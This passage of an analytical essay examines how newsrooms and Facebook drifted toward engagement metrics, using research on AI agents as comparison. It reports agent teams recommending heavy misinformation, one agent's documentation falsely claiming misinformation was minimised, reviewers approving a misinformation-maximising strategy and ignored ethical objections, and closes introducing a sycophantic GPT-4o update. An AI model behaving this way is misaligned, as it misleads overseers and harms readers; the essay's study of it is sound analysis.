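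A more cautious approach leaves the headline generator unchanged. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) use past results to learn which broad style suits each article, such as a summary or a curiosity headline. The generator then produces headlines until one has the chosen style. Suppose a quarter of its headlines use curiosity, including every one that contains the word "shocking". Always choosing that style would raise the word's frequency from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent, far below 43.7. This limit would weaken if a publisher later trained a new generator on the chosen headlines.

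### Teams of agents

These models worked alone, whereas a newsroom divides its work among many people. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams given the same tasks. Each agent was a language model with an assigned role. Most ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had trained to follow published principles of behaviour. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

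One task was to build software that recommends 50 news articles from a collection that includes fake ones. The recommendations had to get at least 5 million views and contain less than 5 per cent misinformation, which allows at most two fake articles. The researchers deliberately made these goals conflict by giving fake articles more views on average. In each team, a project manager split up the job, and coding agents reviewed one another's work.

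Across 50 runs of each kind, the teams' software attracted more views than the single agents' software and recommended more misinformation. On scales from 0 to 1, teams scored 0.087 higher for views and 0.142 lower for avoiding misinformation. Single agents most often combined a language model's judgement with fixed safeguards, such as filtering out headlines in capital letters, while teams usually relied on the language model alone.

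In one pair of runs, the single agent's software recommended 20 per cent misinformation and drew 2.7 million views, while the team's recommended 88 per cent and drew 4.1 million. One of the team's agents had written in the documentation that the software would minimise misinformation. Another had written ranking code that put the articles most likely to be misinformation first. That order would make sense for a list of articles awaiting moderation, so the cause may have been a misunderstanding rather than a decision to trade accuracy for views.

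The other main result comes from ten business consultancy tasks, based on cases in which American agencies had penalised companies. In one, a bank wanted more profit from customers who often paid late fees, many of them poor or from minority groups. Automated graders scored the proposals from 1 to 7 against Anthropic's principles, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents refused more often, and refusals scored close to 7, which explains some of the gap. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still 2.27 points. But if single agents refused mainly in the worst cases, their remaining proposals came from easier ones, which would inflate the 2.27-point gap.

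In a sample of 74, human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical. The raters did not know which system had written each proposal, but only one person rated each.

Results for other models varied:

- With Claude Opus 4.5, a later version, the ethics gap nearly vanished in the consultancy tasks and in a hospital task. In the news task, single agents and teams both became more careful by about 0.21, so the gap between them stayed the same. A team of the newer agents recommended less misinformation on average than a single older agent.
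- Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1.
- GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams. OpenAI had not trained it on Anthropic's principles, but grading GPT models against OpenAI's own published specification also revealed a gap in only some tasks.
- GPT-5-Mini did better business work alone, partly because its teams often failed to send correctly formatted emails.

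After reading the agents' messages, Shen and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that the work was divided, so an agent preparing financial projections, for instance, dealt with only its own part, and nobody had included ethics in that part. The second is that objections got lost. Some consultancy agents emailed ethical concerns to colleagues, who ignored the concerns and then left them out of later emails.

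Review did little to help. Reviewers in the software teams mostly ran existing tests and approved the work. In one run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the agent responsible for ranking approved it even though it had written a more balanced version itself. Shen and colleagues leave remedies, such as assigning agents to monitor the others, to future work. Across 90 differently organised consultancies, the agents' instructions affected ethics more than team structure did.

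### Newsroom pressures in the experiments

No single experiment combines all the pressures that acted on newsrooms.

| Pressure | El and Zou | Wang and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience picks the winners | Simulated readers | Upworthy's visitors | No |
| Writer learns from past winners | Yes | Yes | No |
| Several workers divide the job | No | No | Yes |
| Revenue | No | No | In the brief, but nobody is paid |
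| Readers can tire or leave | No | No | No |

Professional norms have only a rough counterpart in these experiments. An agent that refused to write the bank's lending plan behaved somewhat like the journalists at LaPlace who rejected traffic targets. But an agent has no salary to lose and no reputation among colleagues to protect, and both influenced whether journalists chased traffic. Gawker's writers did so partly to keep their jobs, while the prestige of the front page gave print staff at the Times a reason not to.

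Leaving out revenue also makes the training easier to stop, since the researcher loses no advertising money. El and Zou trained each model on its winning posts only once, so their results cover only the beginning of the process. In the model of editors' effort, value rises at first and falls only after the spare effort runs out. Llama's lower rate of invented numbers could be an early gain of that kind, or it could last. Checking the models after each of several more rounds of training would help settle this, particularly if the checks also measured what real readers learned from the posts.

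## Judging whether this was emergent institutional misalignment

Editors in several newsrooms changed their work to suit the metrics. The remedy depends on whether an owner knowingly preferred traffic to journalism or nobody made that choice.

### Institution, misalignment and emergence

Sociologists typically use "institution" for complex social forms that reproduce themselves, such as governments, universities and business corporations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*. An institution that is also an organisation consists of people in interlocking roles, each with its own tasks and rules. The word suggests importance and long life, so it fits The New York Times better than Upworthy, which was independent for only about five years. Some economists use the word for rules instead. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) follows the economist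 Douglass North in defining an institution as a humanly devised constraint on how people interact, which would make Gawker's bonus formula an institution. The sociologists' sense is more useful to an auditor, because an organisation can state a purpose that the auditor can hold it to.

Institutional misalignment is a lasting gap between an institution's stated purpose and what its people, rules and software together pursue. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives a good reason to begin with a target fixed in advance. People can call almost any bad outcome "unintended" afterwards, so a bad outcome alone can't show that a system was misaligned. An auditor of Upworthy should therefore use its 2012 launch post as the target. Koechley's 2015 apology shows that he regretted some of the results, but it doesn't show what the company had set out to do.

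The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* explains that emergence combines dependence and autonomy. A tornado depends on the dust and debris that make it up, yet it has features of its own, and scientists can understand it without particle physics. On one account, a property is emergent when the parts produce it by interacting and none of them has it alone, as with a flock of birds. Philosophers call emergence "weak" when it requires no new fundamental forces or powers, and weak emergence is enough for the newsroom case.

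Someone could plan an emergent result, as an engineer might by programming drones to flock. So the drift in newsrooms counts as emergent here only if it came from an interaction and nobody chose it.

### Earlier uses of the idea

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) define alignment in *Gradual Disempowerment* as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and apply the term to economies, states and cultures as well as AI. They consider these societal systems fairly well aligned at present, partly because none can run without human work. Under their definition, a newspaper that misinformed its readers but kept them happy might count as aligned, so an auditor who judges an institution by its stated purpose needs a different definition.

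*From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes an "agential-alignment problem" in corporations, which must make both employees and algorithms serve the organisation's objectives. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that solving this problem is not enough if those objectives are bad. They trace how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the recommendation software, daily active users at the company and quarterly revenue in the market. Each measure may be a reasonable guide to the one before it, but quarterly revenue has little to do with the user's original wish.

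Two papers from 2026 come closest to the newsroom case, although both concern AI systems. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) uses "functional misalignment" to mean a mismatch between what algorithms optimise and what people want, need or value. Lerman calls it "functional, not intended" because the software works as its designers meant it to. Three mechanisms produce it: quick reactions are easier to observe and predict than considered judgements, the software learns from behaviour it has already influenced, and these effects combine across millions of users.

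*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) instead defines misalignment structurally. It can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system, either because the system has the wrong objective or because one side lacks information that the other has. Misalignment is always relative to somebody's goals, so the same system can be well aligned for the company that runs it and badly aligned for the people it affects.

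### Goal displacement, agency conflict, profit and deception

Sociologists described a similar problem long before online news. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) explains how requiring officials to follow rules reliably leads them to value the rules for their own sake, which he calls the displacement of goals. His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot on Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, although he had spent that time on an American ship and at an American base.

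The Times's habit of counting front-page stories in annual reviews looks like goal displacement, because a sign of good work had become a goal in itself. Gawker is a poor match because its writers could lose their jobs, competed on a public leaderboard and changed subject within a day, whereas the officials Merton described have secure careers, face little competition and are slow to adapt. Goal displacement can also happen in a single office with a rulebook, without a distributor or software.

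In a principal-agent conflict, someone delegates work to a person who wants something else and is hard to supervise. For example, a freelance writer paid by the page view might publish rubbish while the owner wants good reporting and can't check every article. Institutional misalignment doesn't require such a conflict, because an owner, editor and writer could all want to inform readers and still fail by trusting the same misleading metric. But the two ideas overlap. LaCroix notes that conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem in economics, since people who share a goal can still fail when one of them lacks information. It seems best to treat a principal-agent conflict as one possible cause of misalignment.

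Profit-seeking or deception could explain the harm instead. An owner may know that traffic and journalism conflict and prefer the traffic, or may announce a purpose without meaning to serve it. To distinguish these explanations, an auditor can look at what people did when they learned of the harm. People who meant to serve the stated purpose have a reason to change what they are doing, even if they can't afford to. A profit-seeker has a reason to change only if customers or advertisers are leaving, and a deceiver has a reason to hide the evidence.

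### The argument and the penny press

The case for calling this emergent institutional misalignment has four premises:

1. The newsroom had a purpose distinct from its metrics.
2. Its decisions moved toward whatever raised the metrics.
3. The purpose suffered as a result.
4. The movement came from staff, software and distributor together, without anyone choosing it.

If only the last premise is false, the newsroom was still misaligned, but somebody made it so.

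A historian might object to the claim about purpose, because newspapers sought large audiences long before the web. The New York Sun launched in 1833 at one cent, when established papers cost about six, and made its money from advertising as well as sales. In 1835 it ran a series of invented reports about life on the Moon. On this view, informing people was always a by-product of selling papers, and editors in 2013 were doing the same job with better tools.

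But a commercial motive doesn't rule out a separate purpose. In its first issue, the Sun promised readers all the day's news at a price anyone could afford, and promised advertisers a good place to advertise. An auditor should look for times when the two aims conflicted and staff gave up traffic for the stated purpose. Some crime editors kept covering prisons although few people read the stories, and print editors at the Times refused to assign stories by predicted traffic. Such choices are better evidence than a mission statement because they involve a sacrifice. If an auditor finds none, the historian is right about that newsroom.

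The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a related objection to defining institutions by their ends: many members may do their jobs only for the pay. This is less of a problem here, because a purpose can guide an organisation's decisions without motivating everyone who works there.

### Metrics as a correction

Editors who once imagined their audience as a relative could learn a lot from data, so following the metrics could have brought them closer to their readers. One newsroom kept investigating a girl's death because of heavy traffic, and a reporter in another thought that long budget stories nobody read were failing the public. These examples show that not every response to metrics should count as drift.

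A better argument rests on the reason for each decision. If data show that readers give up on a budget story halfway through, an editor who wants to inform them has a reason to rewrite it, even if the rewrite brings no extra traffic. But Upworthy's staff drew arrows on images so that Facebook's algorithm would rank their posts higher, and a Gawker editor ordered a post about a television finale without caring what was in it. Those decisions served only the metric, since neither the arrows nor the post had any value apart from the reach they might bring. Nobody has counted how many decisions of each kind newsrooms made, so the size of the drift is unknown even where its direction is clear.

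### Whether readers got what they chose

One defence of editing for engagement is that nobody forced readers to click. It assumes that people's choices show what they want, which economists call revealed preference. If so, an editor who follows clicks is serving readers, and critics who object are putting their own tastes ahead of readers' tastes.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can go wrong even on a platform that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take them away.

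In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and the thoughtful side's preferences are the ones that count. An item is worth v on average to the thoughtful side, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the thoughtful side still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item tempts the impulsive side straight on to the next one. For a user who visits at all, the averages are:

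items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the items the user wanted, and the part with p covers those the user kept consuming after having had enough. The thoughtful side decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the net benefit would be negative.

The table sets W at 1 and v at 1.4.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
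|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Holds the thoughtful side's interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.0 |
| More tempting still | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0 |

The two ways of reaching six items look equally successful on a dashboard, although one helps the user and the other halves the benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform changes only p, the value that produces the longest visits leaves users with no net benefit. Beyond that value, users quit, so the platform would see engagement rise with every change until it suddenly fell to zero.

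Tempting content may also be better. Suppose v rises with temptation, as v = 1.4 + 0.8p. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, visits lengthen from five items to six and the benefit grows from 2 to 3. After that the benefit shrinks, reaching zero when visits are about ten items long. Using metrics could therefore have corrected editors' mistakes at first and harmed readers later, even if editors used them the same way throughout.

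The model fits an endless feed better than a single headline. People may click on a curiosity-gap headline out of ignorance rather than impulse, and Facebook's survey about headlines doesn't show which was more common.

Defenders of clicks can reply that Kleinberg and colleagues assume a reader's thoughtful side is the real one. A reader who enjoys gossip may tell a survey it was a waste of time because that is the respectable answer. Edelman and colleagues, who are critics of revealed preference, concede that attempts to repair it rely on outside judgements. Economists who exclude choices made under addiction, for example, first have to decide what counts as addiction. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person who keeps visiting must expect to benefit, which also gives the defenders some support. If Upworthy's readers came back, as its former employee Stein says they did, the site probably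 left them better off than staying away would have.

This defence works best for a site that exists to please its readers. A newspaper that exists to inform them can satisfy every reader and still fail to do so. It also has duties to people who never click, and their not clicking doesn't show whether they would have liked to know what the headline withheld.

Even so, the premise that the purpose suffered has the least support of the four. It is plausible for headlines, which gave less information when they withheld the main point. For journalism as a whole, the evidence is mostly changes in what newsrooms published and staff accounts, with hardly any measurements of what readers learned.

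### Whether managers chose it

Denton paid for traffic, and Facebook's engineers decided to rank posts partly by clicks. A sceptic may reasonably ask why the result of such decisions should be called emergent.

Someone can choose a metric without choosing everything it leads to. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people rated songs by unknown artists and the site ranked the songs by earlier downloads. The researchers chose this ranking rule, but nobody chose which songs would become popular. A few songs dominated, though a song's popularity varied widely between identical versions of the site and had little to do with its quality.

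The loop between Upworthy's headlines and Facebook's ranking worked similarly, and it could fill a feed with teasing headlines without either company intending it. The case of the German newspapers that posted more political news after Facebook changed its ranking supports this account, because their response to the metric evidently depended on what Facebook rewarded as well as on their editors.

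The experiments with teams of AI agents suggest how people could let this happen without deciding to. Shen and colleagues compare their agents' behaviour to the diffusion of responsibility that psychologists observe in human groups, where each member assumes somebody else is watching for problems. They conclude that a team of well-aligned agents isn't well aligned by default. Großmann draws the same lesson but warns that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The warning applies to newsrooms too, since a bonus scheme can corrupt individual decisions before colleagues interact.

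A manager may not know a metric's effects at first, but one who learns them, has the power to change the metric and leaves it in place has accepted the result. Großmann argues that alignment should be judged by what people intended and knew at the time, as courts do with negligence. That standard protects managers who could not have foreseen the harm, but not those who saw it and kept the arrangement. It also allows for people who lacked the power to change things, such as Upworthy's founders, who could not alter Facebook's ranking however well they understood it.

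### The verdict on each organisation

| | Purpose apart from metrics | Decisions moved toward metrics | Purpose suffered | Nobody chose it | Does the label fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy | Yes | Yes, for headlines | Probably, for headlines | Partly | In part |
| Gawker | Weakly | Yes | In part | No | No |
| The New York Times | Yes | For some online work | Little evidence | Unclear | No |
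| Facebook | Yes, but vague | Yes | Yes, by its own survey | Until 2014 at the latest | Until 2014 |

**Upworthy** had a clear mission, and its staff looked for meaningful stories before they tested anything. The drift from that mission was mainly in the headlines. The founders wanted scale and deliberately used the curiosity gap, so they chose much of what followed. They did not choose Facebook's response or the wave of imitators, and Upworthy restricted clickbait in 2015. The case is mild because the drift lasted two or three years and was mostly confined to one part of the work.

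**Gawker** is mostly a case of incentives working as designed. Its traffic figures were part of its public identity, and Denton, its owner, set the targets, the bonuses and the leaderboard. Individual editors did care about work that drew few readers, and Denton's decision in 2015 to let senior editors pick the best stories suggests he thought he had been rewarding the wrong thing. That would be misalignment in LaCroix's sense of a badly specified objective, but Denton had specified the objective himself.

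**The New York Times** had the clearest purpose apart from traffic and mostly protected it. Traffic influenced its blogs and interactive features, but there is little sign that readers were worse informed as a result. This judgment covers the years before 2015 and relies on interviews with 20 staff members, who may have described their newsroom too favorably.

**Facebook** best fits emergent institutional misalignment for a limited period. Its mission then, to make the world more open and connected, is too vague to test. Cathcart's ideal of ranking posts by relevance was more specific, although he described it publicly only after years of ranking by engagement. The company's own survey found that its software was promoting headlines people didn't prefer. Facebook plainly knew this when it announced its changes in August 2014, and its later reliance on engagement was a choice, even though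 it kept trying to correct the worst effects. Engagement also earned Facebook money, so profit-seeking can explain the same conduct. Advertisers alleged that Facebook hid its faulty video figures, which would have been deception, but the settlement didn't establish whether it had.

The label "emergent institutional misalignment" fits publishers and Facebook together better than any one of them, because the feedback was between publishers' headline tests and Facebook's ranking. But the group had no mission statement, so its purpose is harder to identify than any single company's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the press as an institution is arguably defined by truth, which would supply a purpose, but Facebook had not agreed to serve it.

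### How early it was

Institutions were pursuing metrics at the expense of their purposes decades before 2010, so online news was not an early case of this drift. American television networks had national audience ratings from about 1950 and planned their schedules around them. Later that decade, producers of the quiz show *Twenty-One* deceived viewers in pursuit of ratings by coaching contestants.

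The role of software was newer. Television executives read the ratings and decided what to change, whereas Facebook's ranking adjusted automatically, often before any editor had looked at the figures. A publisher could ignore its own dashboard, but its reach would still depend on the ranking.

Even this was not unique to news. Großmann cites research on predictive policing, in which software sends officers to areas with more recorded crime. The officers then record more crime there, so the software sends still more of them. The research found that this loop can keep escalating even when police accurately record the crime where they are present. Newsrooms were one of several early cases in which learning software helped draw an institution away from its purpose, and they are unusual mainly because so many of their decisions left a public record.

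## Dating the warnings and what was done about them

To judge whether managers knowingly accepted a metric's harm, an auditor needs to find out who learned what, and when. For Facebook, most of the dates come from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to Congress in 2021. The fullest accounts are *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz), *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) and *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz). According to an interview in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, many of the internal posts came from staff who had no part in the decisions they discussed. A memo can therefore prove that somebody at Facebook had the evidence, but not that an executive had read it.

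### Warnings from 2012 to 2019

The last column gives the time from each warning to the next relevant change, whether or not the warning caused it.

| Date | Who had the evidence | What it showed | Public? | Time to a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Upworthy's head of user experience | The site could count shares but not tell how readers felt | Yes | Up to two years (attention minutes) |
| About 2012 | A job applicant at Upworthy | The headline style might fail once everyone copied it | No | Two years or more |
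| 2013 | Journalists covering Upworthy | People saw its headlines as clickbait | Yes | About 18 months |
| June 2013 to January 2014 | Upworthy, in its test records | Packages in the same test had suspiciously unequal views | No | None known; academics reported it in 2024 |
| February 2014 | Felix Salmon | Facebook was rewarding teasing headlines | Yes | Six months |
| March 2014 | Chartbeat | Many visitors left articles within seconds | Yes | Some newsrooms still relied on page views in 2017 |
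| September 2016 | Facebook | It had overstated video viewing for two years | Yes | Two months (a review of its metrics) |
| 2017 | A Facebook employee | Extra points for emoji reactions might spread clickbait | No | About three years |
| April 2018 | Facebook's ranking staff | Daily use on Android phones in India was suffering | No | Five months |
| Summer 2018 | Facebook's data scientists | Many users thought their feeds had got worse | No | Nearly two years, in part |
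| Autumn 2018 | BuzzFeed's chief executive | Divisive posts were spreading furthest | No | About 18 months, in part |
| November 2018 | Facebook researchers | Links with more negative comments got more clicks | No | About 18 months, in part |
| March 2019 | NewsWhip | Anger dominated many publishers' pages | Yes | About a year, in part |
| April 2019 | Facebook researchers | Political parties said they had turned negative to suit the ranking | No | About a year, in part |

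Upworthy's managers heard some of these warnings in person. The job applicant, who later became an editor there, told Gizmodo about asking what the site would do if everyone started writing such headlines. Digiday asked Koechley about clickbait in *For Upworthy, Not All Clickbait is Created Equal*, just as the company announced $8 million in new funding.

Some of the possible harm went unnoticed because nobody measured it. In February 2014 the journalist Josh Stearns wrote on Twitter, in an exchange that Poynter reproduced, that the curiosity gap "doesn't work without trust". He was probably right, but Upworthy's tests did not measure trust.

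In other cases, people had the relevant data but didn't use it in their decisions. Upworthy had recorded the view counts that pointed to its randomisation fault, yet editors kept picking winners from the affected tests. After the video error, Facebook set up an internal review to keep its metrics "clear and up to date". Such a review might catch a wrong average, but it would approve a correctly calculated metric on which bad headlines scored well.

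In the remaining cases, people at Facebook already knew about the problem, so more measurement would not have solved it. Most of these cases concern a single change to the ranking.

### The "meaningful social interactions" change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that he was changing product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that passively watching videos or reading articles was worse for well-being than interacting with people. He expected time on Facebook to fall. The company had already accepted some loss of use from earlier changes, which had cut about 50 million hours a day, according to Nieman Lab.

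Facebook also had a business reason for the change, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. Zuckerberg made part of this public. WGBH (2018) quotes him as saying that time spent interacting with people was more profitable than time spent passively consuming content. According to Gizmodo, Haugen's lawyers later complained to the American financial regulator that he had misled investors about the change.

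Staff put together the new metric, known internally as MSI, in just over a month. It gave points to each response to a post:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five "tokens", which are roughly words. It then multiplied the total by 0.5 if the people involved were members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

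The formula gave an angry comment as many points as a kind one. Suppose a report on school budgets gets 200 likes and five significant comments, while an insulting opinion piece gets 20 likes, 30 angry reactions and 40 significant comments. Before any adjustment, the report scores 350 and the opinion piece 1,370. If every response to the opinion piece came from a stranger, its score would fall to 411, which is still higher than the report's full score.

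To set the points, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who responded to their posts than how, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. But staff also ran experiments to predict how many new posts people would write after receiving extra likes or comments. The points therefore partly reflected what would get people posting again, which may be why a reshare with no added text was worth five likes. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the surveys seemed limited, because Facebook's note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

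Facebook told CNN that it had tested the metric three times on some users before launch, and that the metric was not a "sea change" because the ranking already used likes, comments and shares. Tests in August 2018 found that the metric had slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Accounts differ on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz say it fell, while Metz cites a 2019 internal note that recorded a rise in time looking at the feed.

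### What Peretti and Facebook's staff reported

In an announcement quoted in Nieman Lab's *Facebook drastically changes News Feed to make it “good for people”* (2018), Facebook had told publishers that pages whose posts people didn't react to or comment on could lose the most distribution.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the ranking was rewarding divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. News videos and articles about animals and self-care had trouble spreading. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

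Peretti had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's researchers soon found something similar. In a memo that November, they reported that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation doesn't show that the comments caused the clicks, because an upsetting story may attract both. The researchers still concluded that the financial incentives Facebook's algorithms created did "not appear to be aligned with our mission". They also predicted that some publishers would put profit ahead of their audience's well-being.

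Political parties gave more direct evidence of a response. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks but that ultimately "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. All of them had reason to blame Facebook for their own conduct, though they had little obvious reason to exaggerate how negative they had become.

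Another team warned in 2019 that Facebook was "creating perverse incentives" for the media. According to a Washington Post report reposted as *Right Wing Vs Left Wing Facebook Feeds* (2022), the team's main example was that small opinion sites such as Breitbart got more clicks per employee than large newspapers. That is weak evidence, because repackaging other people's reporting takes fewer staff on any platform. The team also said that publishers were hiring specialists to do this, which would be better evidence if the team had given numbers.

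### Fixes adopted and resisted

| Date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Demote posts with disproportionately many angry reactions | Adopted; effects unknown |
| April 2019 | Limit posts reshared beyond the original poster's friends and followers | Considered for countries at risk of violence |
| Late 2019 | Cut the points for angry and some other reactions worldwide | Cancelled at the last minute |
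| Spring 2020 | Stop boosting political and health posts for their predicted spread through reshares | Adopted |
| April 2020 | Extend that to all posts | Zuckerberg resisted |
| September 2020 | Give angry reactions no points | Adopted |
| August 2021 | Give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts | Tests expanded |

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, recorded Zuckerberg's position after briefing him in April 2020. He was open to testing the wider change, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". That condition was hard to meet because the proposal was meant to stop provocative posts from getting so many comments and reshares, which raised MSI, so a successful fix would probably lower the score. In an undated planning document, Facebook staff also intended to judge such fixes partly by growth metrics that included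 MSI.

Some existing protections were also weaker than they looked. When Facebook judged a post to be bad, it could halve the post's ranking score. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Halving a billion leaves 500 million, enough to keep the post at the top of the feed.

Staff also weighed political fears in 2019, when they discussed dropping a tool that limited the spread of articles shared by people who hadn't read them. The company's studies suggested that dropping it would send more traffic to politically extreme sites, especially on the far right. Staff worried that those publishers would then accuse Facebook of having suppressed them. Facebook eventually removed the tool.

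The angry reaction is the clearest case of a known fault that took years to correct. In 2017 an employee warned that the extra points might open "the door to more spam/abuse/clickbait inadvertently", and a colleague replied, "It's possible." By 2019 data scientists had confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in September 2020, users saw less misinformation and were as active as before. A test in 2019 could have shown that the change would not reduce user activity.

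Its importance is easy to overstate, however. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that Facebook gave anger the same weight as the other new reactions. A 2020 document counted 429 million angry reactions and 63 billion likes a week. Even at five points each, the angry reactions came to about 3 per cent of the points from likes. They could decide how particular posts ranked, but the 30 points for comments probably did more to reward arguments.

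### Facebook's defence and the false alarms

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, denied that the company ignored inconvenient research. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) argues that a proposal can be considered and still rejected because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. His argument is a fair response to the broadest accusation, since Facebook did adopt several fixes, but it is unconvincing about the angry reaction, where the feared drawback never appeared.

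In *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson told Fox Business that political divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is true but doesn't address whether the ranking pushed publishers toward divisive posts. In written answers to senators, Facebook (2021) said it would not consider a team successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. By that standard, the team behind MSI had a serious problem by 2019.

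Those warnings look clearer now than they did at the time, when there were also warnings that turned out to be wrong. Fortune (2018) reported that Facebook's shares fell 4.5 per cent the day after the January announcement, as investors worried about revenue. The internal note from 2019 records that MSI increased revenue. A manager who had seen that worry prove mistaken had some reason to discount the next warning.

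Republican leaders complained to Facebook in June 2018, and Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's digital strategist, believed the change was a cover for suppressing conservatives. Breitbart lost 46 per cent of its traffic in the first half of the year, but interaction rates for Fox News and National Review had risen by March.

That October, Facebook (2018) publicised a study of 570 sites known for false news, which found that interactions with them on Facebook had fallen by more than half since the 2016 election. This did not contradict Peretti's complaint, because a list of false-news sites would not include BuzzFeed, but it could easily have persuaded executives that the feed was improving.

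Other evidence was ambiguous. According to Gizmodo, an employee gave a presentation in May 2018 called "Is Ranking Good?" and answered "Probably". The employee argued that ranking increased use of Facebook but weakened what it meant to be someone's friend there, and colleagues disagreed. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) reported NewsWhip's public findings on anger, with the caveat that such stories might have risen without the ranking. It also noted that an outside report had already found in 2017 that highly political publishers were especially good at provoking anger, so the 2018 change can't account for all of the anger.

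An executive could reasonably have been unsure at the end of 2018. By late 2019 that was much harder to justify, because Facebook had its own surveys, the parties' accounts and the data on angry reactions, which all supported the same conclusion. Uncertainty was also a reason to run larger tests, which Facebook could do more easily than almost any other company.

### Upworthy changes course

Upworthy had lost most of its readers before it told them it had gone wrong. It had begun selecting stories more strictly by early 2014, but Koechley did not apologize until March 2015, when he told a conference in London, "We sort of unleashed a monster." O'Leary, the editorial director, told Ingram that the site had dropped the headline style after copycats flooded social media with it.

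Besides changing its headlines, Upworthy retired the job title "curator", laid off several writers who didn't fit the new direction, and hired other writers and fact-checkers. By 2016 it was producing 400 to 500 original articles a month, according to Nieman Lab's *A year into its new original content strategy* (2016).

Upworthy kept some of its old habits. In slides from July 2015, it repeated the apology but also said that the Zach Wahls video's 18 million viewers had helped move the debate on same-sex marriage forward. The audience figure doesn't show whether the video changed anyone's mind. The company also kept testing headlines and images for clicks on Facebook until mid-2018, which one writer said could take more than an hour per post.

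Upworthy remained just as dependent on Facebook. In February 2016 the site had 8.5 million visitors, less than half the number of a year earlier. Monthly video views had risen from 5 million to 256 million, almost all on Facebook. When Facebook later gave publishers' videos less priority, Upworthy faced the same risk as in 2013.

In 2017 Upworthy merged with Good Worldwide, a media company with a similar social mission. Los Angeles Business Journal's *Kindred Spirits Join Businesses* reports that the terms were not disclosed and that the two brands were to stay separate, with Pariser as president. About 20 people lost their jobs, according to Nieman Lab. The merged company told AdExchanger late that year that it was profitable and growing, though several people later disputed this to Gizmodo. In August 2018 it laid off 31 staff, most of them from Upworthy, and Pariser and the editor-in-chief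 resigned, according to Digiday's *‘Corporate drama almost every day’* (2018). Upworthy's managers blamed Good, while a former Good employee said Upworthy had been out of money before the merger. Either way, Upworthy's decline is poor evidence about whether an earlier correction would have helped the company.

### OpenAI withdraws an update

OpenAI went through a similar sequence in days instead of years. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

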